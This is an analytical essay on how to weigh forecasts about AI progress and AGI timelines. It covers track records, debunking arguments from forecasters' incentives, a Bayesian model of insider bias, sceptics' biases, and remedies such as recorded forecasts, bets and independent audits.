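AI companies can earn record revenue while economic growth stays ordinary. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, about 0.09% of world output. Revenue that small could beat every forecast without showing up in economic growth figures. If it doubled every year, it would reach a tenth of today's world output in about seven years. If it grew tenfold every year, as Anthropic's did for several years, it would take about two. Lifland and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year, and they expect that growth to slow soon. AI therefore looks more like a normal technology to people who focus on the level of revenue than to people who focus on its growth.

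Ordinary growth also doesn't refute most enthusiasts' forecasts, because few of them predicted faster growth by now. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. According to AEI's *The End of Work*, Amodei has described two exponentials, one in AI's capabilities and a slower one in its economic adoption. His boldest economic forecast, quoted in Carnegie Endowment (2026), is that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, a window that ends around 2030.

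So the enthusiasts have a good record on tests and revenue, and hardly any record on economic change. The two well-known forecasts about work that have come due, Hinton's and Altman's, were both too fast. Two cases are too few to establish a bias, but they give no reason to trust predictions about jobs just because people like Todd have been right about test scores. The distinction between what machines can do and how they affect employment is an old one. In his 1960 passage, Simon was badly wrong about machines' abilities but expected many people to stay employed.

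### Who picked the questions

A forecasting record depends on which forecasts are scored. AI Forecast Ledger logs the "loudest" predictions, and only one of the five it has settled came true. Todd looks mainly at questions put to forecasting panels and finds that nearly everyone expected progress to be slower than it was. Both findings can be right, because predictions usually attract attention by being extreme, while panel questions tend to ask about the next step in a familiar trend.

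Panels also prefer questions with a clear numerical answer, which favours tests in mathematics and programming. Companies can train AI more easily in those fields because a computer can check the answers. If forecasters had spent 2025 predicting how well AI would run a small shop or look after a patient, more of their forecasts might have been too fast, like the one about laundry. A forecast about FrontierMath is also of little use to a minister planning for unemployment. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, complains that AI questions have rarely been tied to particular decisions.

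People can disagree about whether a forecast came true even when the test is well chosen. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver said AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen said it would need one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute has since reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems have probably caught up on its test. If so, Cowen was right and Silver's forecast was far too slow. But Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range with plenty of data, and the harder ones are still pending. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is fair.

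Todd's results are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because several of them depended on the same trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd writes that he often put his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the slower one before it. The faster trend continued, so his forecasts for mathematics and programming were both too low. Forecasters who expected a return to the slower trend were wrong on several questions for that one reason. If progress had returned to the slower trend in 2025, a similar review might have found that almost everyone's forecasts were too fast.

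The same caution applies to longer forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from steady work and money, which people can predict fairly well, from progress that needs new insights, which they can't. Eighteen months of rising scores show that steady work was enough for that period, but not whether it will be enough for AGI. The computer scientist Danny Hillis found MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" when he visited in 1974. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems were looking harder.

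Even forecasters who expect AGI around 2050 should have moved their dates earlier if AI progress over the past 18 months surprised them, because some of the obstacles they expected are gone. How far they should move depends on which obstacles those were. Someone who thought AI could never do original mathematics has more to reconsider than someone who thought it would struggle to run a business unsupervised.

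Some of the boldest forecasts will soon be testable. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says that Anthropic is apparently the only AI company with an official timeline. Anthropic expects systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by early 2027. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Altman has said AGI will probably arrive before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Anthropic's forecast is more useful because it has an earlier deadline and describes what the company expects to see.

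## When does the origin of a forecast justify discounting it?

Until the predicted dates pass, most readers have to judge AGI forecasts partly by who makes them. Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. Even if he is right, their forecasts may still be correct, just as it may rain when a shopkeeper who wants to sell umbrellas predicts it.

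The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim just because of where it came from. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”*, a psychology paper, quotes a newspaper headline suggesting that a woman's belief in God is only a chemical reaction in her brain. Her belief that Paris is in France also depends on chemical reactions in her brain, so having a physical cause can't by itself discredit a belief.

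Some causes of a belief are grounds for doubting it, and a debunking argument tries to weaken a belief by pointing to such a cause. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives an example of a harmless cause. He believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory explains his belief and is also a good reason for it. The same could be true of a forecaster who expects AGI soon because she has tested the next model. If she expects it because her friends do, that explains her forecast but is not a good reason for it, unless her friends know something.

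*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses a harder case. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction about meaning, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed him that he might hold his view only because he had gone to Oxford.

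Vavova argues that people should change their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. She imagines volunteers who find some data on pet therapy convincing, then learn that hidden images had primed half of them to be convinced. A volunteer can't rule out having been primed by saying that the data were convincing, because a primed volunteer would say the same.

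Cohen had reason to worry because he thought the two universities were equally good and knew the same arguments. A San Francisco researcher whose colleagues all have short timelines is in a different position, because AI company staff have evidence that outsiders lack, and their timelines might differ even if nobody were biased. A critic therefore needs independent evidence of distortion, such as a record of predicting advances too early. An insider can't answer the critic by insisting that AGI is close.

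Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) argues that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one reasonable conclusion, which makes it less troubling that a person's community influenced which one they reached. This could apply to AGI forecasts, which depend heavily on people's starting beliefs. Vavova replies that people can also break their own standards, as a forecaster would by demanding a track record from strangers but not from friends. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* argues that when a belief's origin is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up, the worry is a reason to investigate further.

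### How much an insider's word should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how bias reduces the value of a forecast. Suppose an outsider gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by a certain date, and then hears insiders say that it will ("soon"). The new probability is:

0.2 × t / (0.2 × t + 0.8 × f)

Here t is the chance that insiders would say "soon" if AGI were coming by that date, and f is the chance that they would say it if AGI were not. If t is 0.9 and f is 0.6, the 20% rises to 27%. If f is 0.2 instead, it rises to 53%. People who accept that insiders would probably notice AGI coming can still disagree about f.

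An f of 0.6 is possible even if only half of insiders are biased. If that half would say "soon" whatever the evidence, and the other half would wrongly say it 20% of the time, f is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6.

| What the outsider hears | Chance of hearing it if AGI is coming by the date | Chance of hearing it if AGI isn't | The outsider's 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful insiders say "soon" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 53% |
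| Excitable insiders say "soon" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Insiders who ignore the evidence say "soon" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |
| Excitable insiders say "not soon" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6% |
| A habitual sceptic says "not soon" | 0.8 | 0.95 | 17% |
| A habitual sceptic says "soon" | 0.2 | 0.05 | 50% |

If insiders ignore the evidence, their forecasts should leave the outsider's probability at 20%. *You can always discredit one true story by setting up ten others*, a philosophy paper, similarly concludes that unreliable people's agreement with a claim is usually not evidence for or against it. The outsider should go below 20% only if insiders are more likely to say "soon" when it is false than when it is true. Hype is therefore a reason to ignore a forecast, but not a reason to think AGI is far away.

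A forecast is more informative when it goes against the forecaster's usual inclination. If excitable insiders say "not soon", the outsider's estimate falls from 20% to 6%, a bigger change than if the same people had said "soon". In 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their forecasts to later dates, and readers who thought them biased towards early dates had more reason to take notice.

Nobody can measure f for today's insiders, but older forecasts allow a rough estimate. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and it didn't arrive. An f of 0.27 would raise the outsider's probability from 20% to about 45%. But the survey included people outside AI. In Armstrong's collection of predictions, people working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away 54% of the time. If all those predictions were too early, f would be at least 0.54, and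 the outsider's probability would rise to no more than 29%. Most of the predicted dates haven't passed, so f could be lower.

Selection can raise f even if a job never changes anyone's mind. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* gives the example of philosophers of religion, 70% of whom accept or lean towards the existence of God, compared with 16% of all philosophers in the same survey. Philosophers of religion know the arguments best, but many may have chosen the subject because they already believed in God. Asking AI safety researchers about AGI raises the same problem.

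The value of t is also open to dispute. If AGI depends on a discovery that nobody has made yet, insiders may be no better than outsiders at predicting it. Their forecasts would then be nearly worthless as evidence, even if the insiders were honest.

### Sceptics have reasons to be biased too

Sceptics can have professional or financial reasons to hold to their views. An economist may look foolish to colleagues for predicting 30% growth but probably won't for predicting 2%. A professor who has written a book calling AI a swindle would find it awkward to announce that AGI is close. A newsletter writer's subscribers pay for a familiar point of view. These pressures don't make sceptics' arguments wrong, but hearing "not soon" from someone who would say it almost whatever happened should lower an outsider's probability that AGI is close only from 20% to 17%.

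Some settings put pressure on sceptics instead. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, written by an artist for Tech Policy Press, reports that people who raise doubts about AI in policy and legal discussions apologise for sounding like sceptics, which seems to make others take them more seriously. Surroundings can therefore lead people to understate their doubts as well as exaggerate them.

In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer makes a debunking argument against the idea of an AI revolution. He thinks people believe in it because they are unhappy with modern life and because everyone naturally assumes their own time is the most important. He lists religious and political movements that expected a new age, and recalls predictions that the Human Genome Project would transform medicine and perhaps end death. On this view, people would expect a great change now whether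 or not one was coming.

His examples are good evidence that such expectations are common and often wrong. But he chose failures, and a fair estimate would also count the times people expected a great change and got one. His own essay mentions two inventions that did change the world. He says cars transformed the American landscape within 25 years of going on general sale, and that electric light was just as visible. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the same 25-year period for AI would run until 2047.

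In an earlier essay, *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer argued that if humanity lasts 300,000 years and a person lives for 100, that person is unlikely to live through the most important period of human history because their life covers so little of it. He gave the share as 0.33%, but it is 0.033%.

Scott Alexander's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* argues that this reasoning works for asteroid strikes, which are equally likely in any century, but not for inventions, which come faster when there are more people and more technology. Alexander estimated that about 15% of all technological progress, measured in percentage terms, had happened during deBoer's lifetime. There have been two revolutions on the scale he had in mind, farming and industry, so he put the chance of another in one lifetime at about 30%.

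Alexander's figure depends on how far back he starts counting. In Roodman's series, world output doubled about 15.5 times between 10,000 BC and 2019. Alexander says output tripled during deBoer's life, which is 1.6 doublings, or about a tenth of the total. That would lower the chance of another revolution in a lifetime from 30% to 20%, which is still about 600 times deBoer's corrected figure. Alexander also notes that observation should override any such starting estimate. For example, few babies are born in Los Angeles, but one who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward can be nearly certain of being there.

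It is easy to invent motives, as deBoer found when he wrote about Yascha Mounk, a political scientist who had criticised people for denying AI's importance. DeBoer suspected that Mounk was defensive because he let AI do much of his writing. Mounk objected strongly, and deBoer added a note to the essay saying he believed Mounk. The guess had fitted deBoer's theory of why people believe in AI, but he had no independent evidence for the guess itself.

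### Right about the direction, perhaps wrong about the speed

In November 2026 Williams set out a more cautious scepticism. He doubts the "superintelligence perspective", which holds that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. But he thinks a responsible sceptic has to accept that AI is improving fast and that machines could in principle match every aspect of the human mind.

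Williams, himself a sceptic, thinks none of the sceptical arguments he knows is conclusive. He says sceptics must therefore allow that the enthusiasts might be right, and governments should take that possibility seriously. He also thinks the sceptics with the best arguments accept that AI is heading in the direction the enthusiasts describe, and dispute only how fast and how far it will change things.

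He supports this with cases where sceptical forecasts failed. In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. In the week Williams wrote, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Before the end of 2025, deBoer had written that language models do not reason, citing ChatGPT's loss at chess to a 1978 games console.

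These results are a good reason to distrust sceptics who said AI could never do such things, but they are less help in predicting when superintelligence will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2070 disagree only about the speed of progress. Williams's point matters more for policy, because a government that thinks superintelligence will eventually arrive has reason to prepare even if it rejects the early dates.

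The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further than Williams. After Anthropic employees warned in September 2026 that AI might kill billions of people within a few years, he replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are "not able to create superintelligent AI". Denying that they can do it requires stronger evidence than doubting a predicted date, just as being nearly certain about 2027 requires stronger evidence than giving it a 10% chance.

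### When nobody has to trust the author

Anthropic benefits from impressive claims about Claude, so a reader might reasonably have doubted the Riemann announcement. But Williams reports that others have since independently verified the proof, and mathematicians can check it without trusting Anthropic. Readers can also judge an argument without trusting the person who makes it. They can accept Aschenbrenner's figures for the growth of computing power while rejecting his inference from that growth to AGI, and neither judgment depends on whether he runs an investment fund.

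Published data can also mislead because someone chooses what to publish. If a company runs twenty tests and releases only the three best results, the overall impression may be too favourable even if every number is correct. The reader has to ask what the company would have published if progress had been slow. Most of this problem goes away if an outside group chooses the tests in advance and reports all the results.

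When readers can't inspect the evidence, as with the redacted parts of METR's report on Anthropic, they have to rely on the speaker's word, so the speaker's motives and record matter a great deal. METR's estimate deserves more trust than Anthropic's would because METR doesn't sell Claude, although its staff belong to the same small community as Anthropic's. Secrecy alone doesn't suggest that the evidence is weak, since a company may have good reasons for it, such as protecting its methods from competitors or keeping dangerous knowledge from spreading.

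### Which remedies would help?

The simplest remedy is for people to say whose forecast they are repeating, as *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends. This prevents double counting, but it doesn't make the original forecast more accurate. A commenter on the post cites a laboratory experiment by Anderson and Holt, in which people regularly copied earlier choices and sometimes kept copying a mistake after better evidence appeared. The experiment shows that copying can sustain errors, but it doesn't show that naming a source prevents this.

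The evidence is better for writing down forecasts before discussing them. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see other people's answers. Those students' answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group became no more accurate. Discussion can still help when people exchange reasons. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned people forecasting world events to work alone or in teams, and those in teams were more accurate. It therefore makes sense to record private forecasts first and discuss them afterwards.

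Panels that mix insiders with sceptics can reduce shared errors, but they may not produce agreement. Months of argument between worried and sceptical forecasters in 2023 changed hardly anyone's mind about AI risk. The average of their forecasts may still be more accurate than either side's if the two sides make different mistakes, though nobody can yet check this for AGI.

Disclosing financial interests can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see it better. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount their advice enough to compensate. A reader who learns that a forecaster owns AI shares still has to work out how much to adjust the forecast, and financial disclosure doesn't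 cover the forecaster's friendships or reputation.

Scoring forecasts on questions that resolve by a set date gives readers a record to judge forecasters by. Weather forecasters get a result every day, and when they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. AI forecasters can get similar practice by predicting test scores and revenue, though the skill may not carry over to forecasting AGI.

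Bets also force people to define their terms. DeBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the economy would stay basically normal until February 2029, according to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling quotes him as saying that he chose economic figures because vague terms like AGI let people "move the goalposts endlessly". The LessWrong post *zeshen's shortform* lists some of the conditions, all of which must hold for DeBoer to win. They include American unemployment of no more than 18% and productivity growth of no more than 20% over the three years.

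Those limits favor deBoer in one respect, since productivity could grow 6% a year, about three times its usual rate, without making him lose. They also make the bet a poor test of Alexander's timeline. Alexander gives AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and an even chance by 2034, so he could expect deBoer to win without contradicting his own forecast.

A bet can be more useful when both people publish their odds, because the odds can reveal a disagreement that similar views on AI progress would hide. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) both expect slower progress than *AI 2027* describes, but Remmelt gives himself about a 25% chance of winning, while Marcus gives him about 4%. If Marcus staked ten dollars against each dollar Remmelt staked, both would expect to make money.

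Betting real money may not make forecasts much more accurate. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues (2004) found in *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* that play-money markets predicted American football games about as well as real-money markets. Most of the benefit may come from committing to a clear, public number, which is encouraging for researchers who can't afford to bet.

None of these remedies helps if the most important evidence stays inside the companies. METR's outside investigation at Anthropic led several forecasters to change their dates within days, though it will take time to learn whether the new dates are more accurate. Anthropic and OpenAI could give one outside group the same kinds of records for the same months. That would help show whether OpenAI's smaller acceleration reflects a real difference between the companies or a difference in how they measured it.
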